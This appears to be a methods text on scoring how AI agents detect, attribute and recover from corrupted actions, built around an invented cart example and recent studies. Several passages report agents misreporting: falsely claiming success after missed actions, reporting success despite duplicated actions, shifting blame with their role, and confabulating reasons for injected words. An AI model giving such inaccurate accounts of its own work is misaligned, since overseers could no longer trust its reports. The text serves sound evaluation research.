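*Avatar error in your favor*, a virtual-reality study, reports that typists in Logan and Crump's work detected about 85 percent of inserted errors and 55 percent of corrected ones. The high rate for inserted errors doesn't rule out misplaced blame, since a typist can see an error on the screen and assume they made it. In the virtual-reality study, a computer sometimes made the participant's avatar move a different finger from the one the participant had moved. Participants noticed 33 percent of the swaps that hindered the task but under 2 percent of those that helped.

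An action-corruption test should include faults that happen to help. If the cart agent means to go east but orders west by mistake while its controls are swapped, the cart still goes east. An agent that checks only the cart's position will notice neither the mistake nor the swap.

A language model has no finger movements to time, but its words and behaviour can still point to different causes. At step 9 of the coded run, the agent wrote that it might have miscounted, then ordered the second cart east, which was a good test of its controls but not of its counting. The coder should record the stated cause and the cause implied by behaviour in separate columns.

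### First blame, final blame and blame that lasts

An agent may name several causes before a run ends. The example below compares the coded run with another invented run, in which the agent blames its controls at step 7, the floor at step 8 and its controls again from step 11. In both runs the controls are at fault and exposure comes at step 6.

| | Coded run | Other run |
|---|---|---|
| First blame | Own mistake | Effector |
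| Final blame | Effector | Effector |
| Steps from exposure to first correct blame | 4 | 1 |
| Steps from exposure to first correct blame that lasts | 4 | 5 |

The first blame shows what the agent suspects when it has little evidence, and the final blame shows the diagnosis it would give a mechanic. The time to the first correct blame that lasts shows how long the agent took to settle on the right cause. Timing the first correct blame whether or not it lasted would favour the second agent, which named the right cause early but dropped it one step later.

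*MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that sees a simulated room through its own camera. The agent has to use a mirror to find out the colour of its body, then go to the cube of the same colour. One measure is whether the agent stated the right colour at least once. This would be too generous for a blame test, since an agent that named every cause in turn would pass. The other measure is whether the agent named a colour before any mirror came into view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the right colour at least once in every episode and chose the right cube in 90 percent, but in 62 percent of episodes it had named a colour before seeing a mirror. A cart tester who has logged when the evidence arrived can likewise mark earlier blame as a guess, even if it is right.

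The tester also needs a rule for how long the agent must keep blaming its controls, because an agent that first names them in its last message has had no chance to change its mind. A reasonable minimum is two more results from affected actions, during which the agent neither names a different cause nor gives an order that contradicts its stated cause. If the agent doesn't mention the cause again, the tester can count that as keeping its previous answer. If the run ends before two more results arrive, the tester should treat the attribution time as censored, as with late detection.

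### An agent that blames the environment by default

Suppose the tester collects 40 runs with an effector fault, 40 with an environment fault and 40 in which the agent made a mistake, and records which cause the agent finally blames in each run. The counts are invented, and the example omits observation faults to keep the table small.

| True cause | Blamed effector | Blamed environment | Blamed itself | No cause given | Runs |
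|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effector | 10 | 24 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Environment | 4 | 30 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Own mistake | 2 | 26 | 8 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 16 | 80 | 12 | 12 | 120 |

Recall is the share of runs with a given cause in which the agent named it. This table, called a confusion matrix, gives recall along its rows:

- Effector: 10 / 40 = 25%
- Environment: 30 / 40 = 75%
- Own mistake: 8 / 40 = 20%

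Precision is how often an answer is correct when the agent gives it, and is calculated from the columns. It is 10/16 (62.5 percent) for "effector" and 30/80 (37.5 percent) for "environment".

The agent blamed the environment in 75 percent of the runs with a faulty floor (its recall), but also in 50 of the 80 runs with a normal floor (62.5 percent). The difference is 12.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −5 to 30, so these runs don't show that a faulty floor makes the agent more likely to blame the environment. An agent that always answered "environment" would have a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 33.3 percent, close to this agent's 37.5 percent.

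"Effector" is a rarer answer and a more informative one. The agent gave it in 25 percent of runs with an effector fault and in 6 of the other 80 runs (7.5 percent), so it was 3.3 times as common when true, compared with only 1.2 times for "environment".

Precision also depends on how many runs of each kind the tester includes. If there were 80 effector runs and the agent behaved the same way, it would say "effector" correctly 20 times and wrongly 6 times, so precision would rise to 77 percent while recall stayed at 25 percent. The full table is therefore worth publishing, along with the number of runs of each kind.

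A tester who used only effector faults would see only the first row. A second agent could have the same first row but also identify 36 of 40 environment faults and 34 of 40 of its own mistakes. That agent responds to evidence but is misled by something about swapped controls, while the first agent blames the floor whatever happens. The two would score the same on an effector-only test, and an agent that always blamed the controls would score 100 percent.

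Control runs also help to expose an agent's default answer. If the tester copies a fault-free run, asks the agent in the copy what explains the last result, and the agent blames the floor, a planted fault can't be the source of that answer.

An agent can reasonably start by suspecting one cause if that cause really is more common. In Berniker and Kording's model, the body is initially the more likely cause, while an agent whose tools have nearly always worked may do well to suspect the environment first. The cart agent's mistake is to keep blaming the floor after the second cart has moved normally on it.

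### Scoring probabilities

If the agent gives a probability pₖ to each cause k, the tester can use the Brier score:

B = Σ (pₖ − yₖ)²

Here yₖ is 1 for the true cause and 0 for the others. A score of 0 is perfect, and an agent that is certain of a wrong cause scores 2.

Suppose an agent always assigns a probability of 0.7 to the environment, 0.2 to the effector and 0.1 to itself. In runs with an environment fault it scores 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14, where lower is better. It scores 1.14 when the effector is at fault and 1.34 when the agent itself made the mistake, so the average over equal numbers of each is 0.87. This is worse than the 0.67 it would score by assigning one third to each cause, even though its top answer is right in a third of runs. Listing the score for each cause shows where the average comes from.

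The Brier score also gives the agent no reason to exaggerate. If the evidence supports probabilities qₖ and the agent reports pₖ, its expected score is:

Σ pₖ² − 2 Σ pₖqₖ + 1 = Σ (pₖ − qₖ)² + (1 − Σ qₖ²)

The first term on the right is zero only when the report matches the evidence. The second is the uncertainty that the evidence leaves, which the agent can't reduce by changing its report. With one cart, and the controls and the floor equally likely to be at fault, that uncertainty is 0.5. An agent that reports 0.5 for each scores 0.5 whichever is at fault. An agent that reports one of them with certainty scores 0 or 2, for an average of 1. A tester who scored only the top answer would mark the second agent right half the time and couldn't fairly score the first, because its two answers are tied.

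Once the second cart has moved normally, the evidence supports a 0.95 probability that the controls are at fault, and the remaining uncertainty falls to 0.095. Subtracting 0.095 from an agent's average score over many such runs leaves the part due to poor judgement.

### A word the model did not choose

An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 is similar to Logan and Crump's experiment with inserted errors. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

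A model could reach this answer by rereading the conversation and judging that it would not have said "bread". Lindsey tested whether it also drew on its earlier internal state by adding the pattern of activity that represents "bread" to the model's activity while it was reading the sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

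Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words and measured how often the model denied intending the word. The rate fell when he added the pattern for that word at layers slightly past the middle of the network. Adding it after the forced reply had no similar effect, which suggests that the model's answer depended on what it had been representing before the word appeared. He also added patterns for unrelated words to check whether any interference would lower the rate. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though newer models have since replaced all the ones he tested. He stresses that such abilities are unreliable and that the setting is artificial.

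The question is an incomplete test of attribution because it offers only "I meant it" and "it was an accident", when the true answer is that someone else put the word there. Lindsey calls his measure the apology rate, but a model that apologises has noticed the mismatch and may still be accepting the blame, as the typists did. A cart tester who asks a similar question should add the option "something changed my order after I gave it".

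### Blame that changes with the role

Few studies from 2026 score an agent's own explanation of why its action failed. The diagnosis methods covered in the overview *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) mostly analyse finished runs from outside. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) comes closer, though the model it tests doesn't have to control the robot whose action it assesses. The benchmark gives the model a record of that action, including observations from before and after, and separately scores whether the model judges the outcome correctly, what cause it names, which direction of recovery it chooses and how it would carry out the repair.

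*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to an attribution test. Psychologists have long reported that people tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. Li and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They generated 200 records of failures that could reasonably be blamed on either the agent or something outside it. Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, choosing between an internal and an external cause each time.

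In half of the records, one agent planned the work and another carried it out. In 31 of these 100 cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 blamed something external when it answered as the agent but blamed the agent when it answered as the reviewer. It did the reverse in 8 cases. For GPT-5.1, the counts were 23 and 3. If the answers had changed only by chance, the two directions should have been about equally common, so the imbalance is good evidence that the role affected what the models blamed.

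The default also depended on who else could be blamed. In the other 100 records, the agent had been working for a person. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles 94 times, compared with 42 times when the other party was an agent. A tester who finds that an agent blames itself too readily in one setting can't assume it will in another.

These records have no correct answers, so Li and colleagues also built a set that does. In it, a model answered questions about financial reports or wrote database queries, using documents that an earlier stage had retrieved. The cause of a wrong answer was labelled external if the documents lacked the necessary evidence and internal if they contained it. A third label covered correct answers. Three models diagnosed these cases without special training. QwQ-32B did best on the financial questions, choosing the right label in 53 percent of cases, and Qwen3-30B-A3B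 did best on the database queries, with 48 percent. A smaller model that Li and colleagues trained for the task reached 71 and 61 percent, although changing its role still changed its answer in 12 and 22 percent of cases.

The cases came from runs of another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, so the models were not diagnosing their own failures, and missing documents are an input fault rather than a corrupted action. But the effect of the role matters for any test that questions the agent. "Why did your cart go west?" and "Why did the agent's cart go west?" may get different answers about the same move. A tester can put each question to separate copies of the run and report how often the blame changes and in which direction.

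## Scoring adaptation and recovery

An agent that correctly attributes a fault to its controls still has to get the cart to its goal. The tester can measure four things: whether the agent's next action changed, whether any change suited the fault, whether performance recovered, and how much extra effort recovery took.

### Four measures of the response

The table shows these measures for the four original cart runs and for the coded run, in which the agent ordered east twice, checked two instruments and then ordered west. A fault-free run takes eight steps.

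| Run | Next action changed | Change that suits the fault | Goal | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went on ordering east | No | No | Missed | – |
| Retried (fault affected one action) | No | No | Step 10 | 2 |
| Changed rows | Yes | No | Missed | – |
| Ordered west | Yes | Yes | Step 10 | 2 |
| Coded run | No | Yes, from step 10 | Step 14 | 6 |

A program can fill in the first column from the command log. Kraishan compares the first call after a fault with the call that failed, and counts a different tool or different arguments as replanning. His reasoning models replanned 10.4 percentage points more often than their siblings, with no clear difference in recovery. The new action may be wrong, as it was for the agent that changed rows. Because each of Kraishan's faults occurred only once, an agent could also recover by repeating the failed call, which would count as not replanning.

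The tester needs φ to judge whether a change suits the fault. With the controls swapped, a command to go west from (3, 3) brings the cart closer to its goal, and an agent that trusted its controls would have no reason to give that command. An agent choosing at random among four commands would give it a quarter of the time, so one such command could be luck, but three in a row would happen by chance in only 1 of 64 cases.

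An agent can also choose the right remedy and carry it out badly. *From Detection to Action* (2026), which studies language-model agents that control industrial processes after a fault, scores plans and actions separately. A plan is correct if it fits the process's rules and current state, and an action is correct if it implements the intended decision within the permitted limits. A cart agent that writes "I will steer in reverse" and then orders east has a correct plan and a wrong action.

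An agent that recovers from a fault may still not finish the task. In *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), two agents that repaired failed calls recovered from about half of the timeouts, while a plain agent recovered from none. The repairs took more calls, and overall success did not improve.

### Two meanings of "recovery rate"

"Recovery rate" can mean the share of runs that recover or the speed at which performance returns. The share is:

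R = (exposed runs that recover) / (exposed runs)

The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as recovering, such as reaching the goal within 20 steps. The speed is:

V = (P₂ − P₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

P₁ is performance at step t₁, just after exposure, and P₂ is performance at a later step t₂. For the cart, P can be the share of runs in which it has reached the goal or just moved closer to the goal.

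Suppose one agent recovers in nine of ten runs, but P takes nine steps to rise from 0 to 90 percent. Another agent recovers in only three of ten runs, but in a single step. These numbers are invented, like all the others about the cart. The first agent has the higher share (90 percent against 30), but the second has the higher speed (30 points per step against 10). A paper that reports only a "recovery rate" could rank either agent first, depending on whether the term means share or speed.

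Some studies report a recovery time instead. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as the time between a tool failure and the agent's return to correct execution. It reports 1 to 2.5 seconds per failure for agents that consult the language model at every recovery step. It calls the time "effectively infinite" for a system that runs to the end with steps silently missing. An average over successful recoveries leaves such runs out, so censored runs need to be handled the same way for recovery times as for detection times. Recovery time also depends on where measurement starts, since measuring from detection excludes the time the agent took to notice the failure.

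### Three reference levels

A success rate of 55 percent under a fault is hard to interpret without baselines. Runs of the same agent without a fault show how well it normally does. Running its usual policy unchanged under the fault shows how well it would do without adapting. An informed run, in which the tester tells the agent what the fault is, shows how well it could do without having to identify the fault itself.

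Suppose the tester mixes different routes and fault lengths and gets these success rates:

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Fault-free | 80% |
| Fault, informed agent | 70% |
| Fault, ordinary agent (observed) | 55% |
| Fault, unchanged policy | 30% |

The share of the loss that the agent regains is:

(observed − unchanged) / (ceiling − unchanged)

The agent's recovery is (55 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 50 percent against the fault-free ceiling and (55 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 62.5 percent against the informed ceiling. The fault could have lowered the score by 50 points, and the agent regained 25 of them. It would have regained another 15 if it had known what the fault was, but even an informed agent could not have regained the last 10. An operator who wants to know how much damage remains should use the fault-free ceiling. The informed ceiling is better for judging how well the agent coped, since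 it doesn't penalise the agent for damage that knowing the fault would not have repaired.

Both percentages are imprecise. With 100 independent runs in each condition, the 95 percent intervals are roughly 27 to 73 percent for the first and 33 to 92 percent for the second. The intervals widen when the fault does little harm, because the denominator is small. The tester should therefore publish the four success rates as well as the ratio.

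A simpler measure is the share of the fault-free score that the agent keeps. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) calls this the resilience ratio. In its experiments, tool faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, so agents kept 40 percent. The cart agent would keep 55/80, or 69 percent. But the unchanged policy would keep 30/80, or 37.5 percent, without responding to the fault, so a high ratio may only mean the fault was mild.

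### Choosing the reference runs

"Unchanged" can mean replaying the orders from a fault-free run, or choosing at each position the order that the agent would give there without a fault. If one eastward move goes missing, the replay leaves the cart a square short. The second policy orders east again because the cart hasn't reached column 7, and the cart arrives one step late. A retry therefore counts as recovery when compared with the replay, but not when compared with the second policy. The second policy is the better baseline for adaptation because it includes everything the agent would do if it never compared results with orders. With a language model, the tester can approximate this policy by showing the model only the goal and the current observation at each step. Losing the history may make the model worse at the task itself, so the tester should first try this on fault-free runs.

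In an informed run, the tester should describe the fault just after the first abnormal result, because an agent that knew from the start might plan a route that avoids it. The description also has to be specific. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that corrupts the responses of simulated tools. One of its prompts warns that tools may fail and outlines how to respond. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success under faults rose from 22 to 42 percent, compared with 77 percent without faults. The prompt doesn't tell the model which tool has failed or how, so the 42 percent is for an agent that was only warned, and a fully informed one might do better.

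An agent's fault-free performance isn't always its best either. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated lockbox, a puzzle whose moving parts block one another. With accurate reports of what each action had done, the model solved it in 23.3 percent of trials. When they reversed the reported outcome with a probability of 40 percent, its success rate was about 2.85 times as high. The model tended to repeat the same sequence of moves, and such loops were rarer at that noise level. Zenkri and Brock corrupted observations rather than actions, but a dropped action might also break a loop. The share of lost performance that an agent regains could then exceed 100 percent.

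Fault-free runs may also disagree. Kraishan counts a run as recovered only if every recorded field of the final state matches the model's own fault-free run, yet two fault-free runs matched in only 63.3 percent of cases. The check is simple for the cart because it has a single goal. If a task has several acceptable endings, the tester should either accept all of them or treat the agreement rate between fault-free runs as the ceiling for the recovery rate.

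### The cost of getting back

Zhu and colleagues build each ToolMaze task as a graph of tool calls and list every valid route through it, so they know the fewest calls that could finish the task after a fault. Their Perturbation Recovery Rate, published in June 2026, is a share of the form R above. It counts the exposed runs in which the agent used a valid strategy: a retry after a temporary fault, another route, or a justified stop. They give each exposed run a cost:

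C = 1 − [c* / max(c, c*)] × success

Here c is the number of calls the agent made from the first faulty response to the end, c* is the smallest number that would have been enough, and success is 1 or 0. After the cart's first wrong move, four orders to go west are enough. An agent that gives ten orders before the cart arrives has a cost of 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The coded run used eight, so its cost is 0.5. A failed run has a cost of 1, whether the agent gave up at once or used every step.

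The minimum of four assumes that the agent knows the cause after one wrong move. An agent that first tests the second cart needs five orders and has a cost of 0.2, although the test was sensible. If the agent can't identify the fault without a test, the tester should include the test in c*. Here that raises c* to 5 and reduces the agent's cost to 0.

ToolMaze's recovery rate counts only exposed runs, whereas its Recovery Cost averages over all runs and counts each unexposed run as 0. If two agents both recover in half of their exposed runs, at an average cost of 0.6 in those runs, they have the same recovery rate, but the agent with the smaller share of exposed runs has the lower Recovery Cost.

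| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Exposed runs | 100 | 40 |
| Recovery rate | 50% | 50% |
| Average cost over all runs | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Average cost over exposed runs | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Agent B looks more efficient only because it met the fault less often, perhaps because it often failed before reaching the faulty tool. Zhu and colleagues describe a cost of 1 as outright failure to recover, but agent B's average over all runs would be only 0.4 even if it failed every time it met the fault. Dividing the total cost by the number of exposed runs fixes this.

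The rate and the cost can also conflict for a single run. If an agent works around a faulty tool but later fails for another reason, the run still counts as recovered because the rate doesn't depend on the final outcome, but its cost is 1.

### When stopping is the right response

If the tester permanently drops every order to go east or west, no agent can reach column 7. The best it can do is stop and explain why. Zhu and colleagues count this as recovery, and the warning prompt in ToolMaze includes an instruction to do it. Without this rule, an agent that reported the problem clearly would score no better than one that kept giving useless orders until its steps ran out.

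However, performance hasn't returned, because the cart is still in the wrong column. Counting a stop as recovery can also reward an agent that gives up too easily. If 40 of 100 runs are impossible to complete and the agent stops at the first odd result in all 100, it gets a recovery rate of 40 percent without completing any of them.

A justified stop is better scored as adaptation without recovery, since the agent's behaviour suits the fault but its performance doesn't return. The tester can then report both the share of impossible runs in which the agent made a justified stop and the share of solvable runs in which it stopped needlessly. An agent that always stops would do badly on the second measure. A justified stop should also rest on evidence. After one dropped action, the agent can't know whether the next one will work, so stopping then is a guess, even if the fault turns out to be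 permanent.

### Phone agents that retry by default

Some agents recover because of a habit they would show anyway, such as retrying. Liu and colleagues ran eight open models on the 116 tasks of AndroidReality, with one kind of disturbance per task. They report that performance dropped least under action faults for most agents, and they attribute this to retrying by default. The second kind of unchanged policy would often retry too.

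Their figures support the claim only weakly. For at least four of the eight models, another class of disturbance caused a smaller drop than action faults did. For GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, the drop was 2.3 points with pop-ups and other interruptions and 12.5 points with action faults. The published percentages imply that only 28 tasks had an action fault, so a 12.5-point drop amounts to three or four tasks.

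The action faults were also mild. The random-drop fault discarded each action with a probability of 0.08. An agent that takes ten actions has a 43 percent chance (0.92¹⁰) of losing none, so some runs may have contained no fault to recover from. A frozen screen was much more harmful. On those tasks, the average success of six GUI-Owl models fell from 69 to 47 percent, perhaps because repeating a tap doesn't help while the screen is frozen.

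Default retrying also fails when the agent doesn't notice that an action went missing, as in the runs that Liu and colleagues saw end in a false claim of success. Such runs can end early, which makes average step counts misleading. Under action faults, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B took 0.5 fewer steps on average than in clean runs, but its success rate fell by 19.6 points. To measure how many extra steps recovery takes, a tester should compare step counts only between runs that succeeded.

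### When a retry does the job twice

Suppose the cart also has a command that unloads one parcel. The agent issues the command, but the display shows the parcel still on board. The command may have been dropped or may be waiting in a queue.

| First order | Agent repeats it at once | Agent never repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | One parcel unloaded | None unloaded |
| Delayed | Two parcels unloaded | One unloaded |

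The agent sees the same display in both cases when it has to decide. Retrying mends the dropped order but duplicates the delayed one.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured duplicate actions by the software that carries out a model's tool calls. (An operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once.) Xu recorded 96 model responses and replayed them through several versions of the software while injecting faults. In one set of trials, the target system carried out the action, but its reply went missing or arrived late. Three simple versions of the software each repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the version with all the safeguards never did.

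Whether an action was duplicated depended on its type. The simple versions always added a second alert and updated a support ticket twice. They never moved a case to its next status twice, because the target checked the current status and rejected the second request. Updating a ticket twice may leave the same final record as updating it once, so a tester who compares only final states could miss the duplicate.

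The full version gives each action an identity that the target recognises, keeps a record of unfinished actions, and checks with the target what happened after a failure. When Xu switched off only this check, the software still made no duplicates, but in all 100 trials on Linux it could not determine whether the action had taken effect and did not recover. With the check on, it recovered in all 100. Avoiding duplicates and recovering therefore need separate scores. Because the model responses were recorded in advance, the trials show how the software behaves, not what a model would decide after seeing the fault. The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

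*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested live agents on simulated services such as billing and email, and told them to perform every action exactly once. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, frontier models duplicated the action in only 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked the records before retrying. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again.

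More careful checking can't remove this risk of duplicating an action, as Li proves by comparing two worlds. In one, the first request never takes effect. In the other, it takes effect after a delay δ. Suppose the agent always completes the task in the first world within time T, which requires resending the request by then, and that the records take time λ to show a new action. If δ is longer than T + λ, the agent sees exactly the same things in both worlds until it resends. It therefore resends in the second world too, and the action happens twice.

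The agent can avoid this problem if it knows the longest possible delay, because it can wait until that time plus λ has passed and then check. The instructions for a cart test with delayed commands should therefore state the maximum delay. The agent can also avoid the problem if the service accepts an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and not carry it out again. When Li made keys available for every action, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent.

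Li scores task success separately from exactly-once success. A run fails on exactly-once success if any action happens too many times, even if the agent later undoes the extra action, for example by refunding a double charge. The agent's own report is a poor guide to exactly-once success, because agents reported success in 90 percent of the runs that contained a duplicate. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) likewise recommends measuring whether the agent reached the final state safely as well as whether that state is correct.

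The log should also show whether the model or its software made each retry, so that testers don't attribute duplicate actions to the model when its software caused them. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times. In Li's experiments, automatic retries that the model couldn't see reduced exactly-once success from 72 to 50 percent.

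Whether a retry was a good decision depends on what the agent could know, not on which fault the tester injected. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore replays each decision in every hidden situation consistent with what the agent saw. It checks whether the agent had grounds to retry, whether any action was carried out twice or not at all, and whether the task was completed. A cart tester can do this by running the same response to the unchanged parcel display twice, once with a dropped order and once with a delayed one. Retrying at once succeeds only if the order was dropped, and never retrying succeeds only if it was delayed. The agent unloads exactly one parcel in both cases if it waits out the maximum delay, looks again, and retries only if the parcel is still on board.

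## How the fault's onset and persistence change the scores

A tester who moves a fault from the middle of a run to the end can lower an agent's detection score without changing the agent. Suppose an agent notices each corrupted action with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. (This figure is invented, like the cart's other numbers.) The chance that it notices at least one of n corrupted actions is:

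1 − 0.8ⁿ

The agent notices the fault in 89 percent of runs when ten corrupted actions are still to come, 49 percent when there are three, and 20 percent when there is one. A less perceptive agent can therefore score higher if it meets more corrupted actions. For example, an agent that has a 0.1 probability of noticing each corrupted action notices the fault in 65 percent of runs with ten of them, compared with the first agent's 49 percent with three.

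### Counting the chances to notice

The tester can allow for this by counting how many corrupted actions each agent issued before it noticed or the run ended. Dividing the number of detections by that total gives a rate per corrupted action. For 1,000 runs of the agent with a probability of 0.2, the expected results are:

| Corrupted actions available | Runs in which it notices | Corrupted actions until it notices or the run ends | Rate per action |
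|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 893 | 4,463 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 488 | 2,440 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.20 |

A single rate is a fair summary only if the agent is equally likely to notice every corrupted action. A second reversed move is probably more suspicious than the first, so it is safer to compare the share of agents that have noticed the fault after the same number of corrupted actions, say three.

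Giving every agent the same number of chances is better still. A fixed onset step doesn't do this, because agents take different routes. Zhu and colleagues instead tie the fault to what the agent does. In ToolMaze tasks that offer several interchangeable tools, only the first one the agent calls is faulty, so the agent meets the fault whichever tool it picks. A cart tester could similarly start the swap at the agent's fourth eastward or westward order, which is step 6 on the usual route.

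The number of steps left also affects the scores. After the reversed move at step 6, the agent has 14 steps for a trip that needs four. If it had visited other squares first and met the swap at (4, 3) on step 17, it would have three steps left for the same trip. It could notice the fault and explain it correctly, but it could not recover. The tester should therefore equalise the number of corrupted actions available and the number of steps remaining at exposure, or report both beside the scores.

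### A fault at the start, in the middle or near the end

If the tester swaps the controls from step 1, the agent never sees them work normally, so it can't notice a change. It can only notice that the controls conflict with its instructions or with the ordinary meaning of "east". If the commands were called A and B and the instructions didn't say what they did, there would be no fault to detect, and the agent would just be learning the controls.

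An early onset can also change the symptom. The cart starts in the westernmost column, so its first order to go east would push it against the wall, and it wouldn't move. To the agent, this would look like a dropped command. A tester who compared this run with the usual one would be comparing different symptoms as well as different onset times.

When the swap begins at step 4, the agent has already made three normal eastward moves that it can compare with later ones. But all three were in row 1 and its first reversed move is in row 3, so the agent that blamed the floor and tried other rows had some reason to. If the swap began at step 3 instead, the cart would roll back from (3, 1) to (2, 1). A second order to go east would then fail on a square where the same order had worked at step 2. That would rule out a floor that had always been reversed there, but not one that had just changed.

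A late fault may never take effect in successful runs. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests language models on a grid game in which the agent collects keys and leaves through a door. The game changes the environment every 25 steps and moves the agent to another square every 50. Every 100 steps, the agent's abilities drift, so that moves may fail more often or sensing may use more energy. For the four stronger models, successful runs lasted between 23 and 85 steps on average, depending on the model and grid size. A typical successful run ended before the drift began, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well these models cope with it.

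Comparing runs that reached the drift with runs that didn't would make the drift look more harmful than it is, because an agent still playing at step 100 was usually struggling already. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also test some disturbances one at a time, but the drift is not among them. They don't score detection either, which would be hard to do in this game because the agent can see in the log when a move has failed.

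### Sudden and gradual faults

All the cart faults described so far start at full strength. A tester can also introduce a fault gradually by lengthening a delay one step at a time, shifting each mouse click a little further from its target, or raising the probability that an order is reversed.

People can correct for a gradual distortion without noticing it. In *Visuomotor Map Determines How Visually Guided Reaching Movements are Corrected*, volunteers moved a handle while the visual feedback rotated by a further 0.5 degrees on each trial. They steered against the rotation but were not aware of it. The two groups had only six people each.

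Gradual onset may also improve the correction. In *Adaptation to gradual as compared with sudden visuo-motor distortions*, Kagerer, Contreras-Vidal and Stelmach (1997) rotated one group's visual feedback in steps of 10 degrees up to 90, and another group's by the full 90 degrees throughout. Once the first group reached 90 degrees, it moved faster and more accurately than the second. It also showed larger after-effects, the errors people make once the distortion is gone. These results concern movement and don't show whether either group knew about the rotation.

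Faults described as "gradual" can follow very different schedules. A 10-degree jump is twenty times the size of the half-degree steps in the other experiment. *Visuomotor Adaptation in Normal Aging* (Buch, Young and Contreras-Vidal, 2003) used steps of 11.25 degrees, one every 45 trials. A tester should publish the whole schedule, since an agent may notice each step when the steps are large.

The onset can also affect what people learn to correct. *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances* describes an experiment in which people learned to reach while a force pushed their hand aside, then reached with the other hand against the same force. The other hand's first errors were about twice as large if the force had been introduced gradually, so less of the learning had carried over. Kluzik, Diedrichsen and colleagues (2008), in *Reach adaptation*, asked whether people in such experiments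 learn about the tool they are holding or change how they control their own arm. *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances* also summarises an experiment on this question, in which people trained with a robot and then reached freely without it. Their after-effects were larger following gradual training, which suggests that they had changed how they controlled the arm.

Both results fit the idea that people treat a sudden disturbance as something outside them and a gradual one as a change in their own body. Awareness might explain the difference. *Intermanual transfer of visuomotor adaptation is related to awareness* found that people who were more aware of a rotation transferred more of their learning to the other hand. Sudden onset increased this transfer only when the rotation was large, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed.

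Other experiments found no benefit from gradual onset. In *State-Based Delay Representation and Its Transfer from a Game of Pong*, people got used to a delay while playing Pong and then made other movements. How much of the adaptation carried over to those movements did not depend on whether the delay had begun suddenly or gradually. In *Locomotor adaptation to gradually and suddenly introduced force*, people walked against a force, and gradual onset produced neither more complete adaptation nor slower forgetting. The human evidence therefore justifies testing both kinds of onset, but not predicting the result of either.

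The Pong study also notes that a gradual schedule contains less total disturbance than a sudden one of the same length and maximum. The same applies to the cart. Suppose the chance of reversal is 0.1 for the first affected order, 0.2 for the next, and so on up to 1. Over ten orders, an average of 5.5 are reversed, compared with all ten under a sudden swap. An agent that notices each reversed order with a probability of 0.2 would detect the gradual fault in 69 percent of runs and the sudden one in 89 percent. This 20-point gap appears even though the agent is equally likely to notice each reversed order in both cases. To test whether gradual onset itself makes a fault harder to notice, the tester should compare agents after the same number of reversed orders.

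People can't reread their earlier movements, but a language model usually has every order and position in its transcript. It could compare the last ten moves with the first ten and find a slow change that no single move reveals. It may not do this unless asked, which the tester can check by questioning a copy of the run. *Different strategy of hand choice after learning* briefly interviewed people after its sudden and gradual forces, asking whether they had noticed a force, whether it acted on one hand or both, when they had felt it, and whether its level had changed. The order of the questions is useful, although the first one reveals that there was a force.

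### One action, now and then, or to the end

A fault that reverses one order and then disappears tests little besides detection. The agent has too little evidence to assign a cause, and its usual behavior corrects the error, as in the run where it retried.

After the first reversed move, however, the agent doesn't know that the fault has gone. From (3, 3) it can order east again or try west:

| Next order | Moves needed if the fault has gone | Moves needed if the fault is permanent |
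|---|---|---|
| East | 4 | 6 |
| West | 6 | 4 |

The figures of 6 assume that the agent changes direction after one more wrong move. If r is the probability that the fault is permanent, ordering east takes 4 + 2r moves on average and ordering west takes 6 − 2r, so east is better when r is below one half and west is better when r is above it. An agent that always retried would look ideal in a test with only one-action faults, but slow to learn in a test with only permanent ones. The tester should therefore report the mix of durations and decide whether to tell the agent what it is.

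An intermittent fault can mislead an agent that tries again and succeeds. Suppose the fault reverses 30 percent of eastward and westward orders at random. After the first reversed move, the next order works with a probability of 0.7, and the agent may conclude that the trouble is over. If it started out equally unsure whether the fault was intermittent or had affected one action only, then after n normal moves in a row:

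P(intermittent) = 0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 1)

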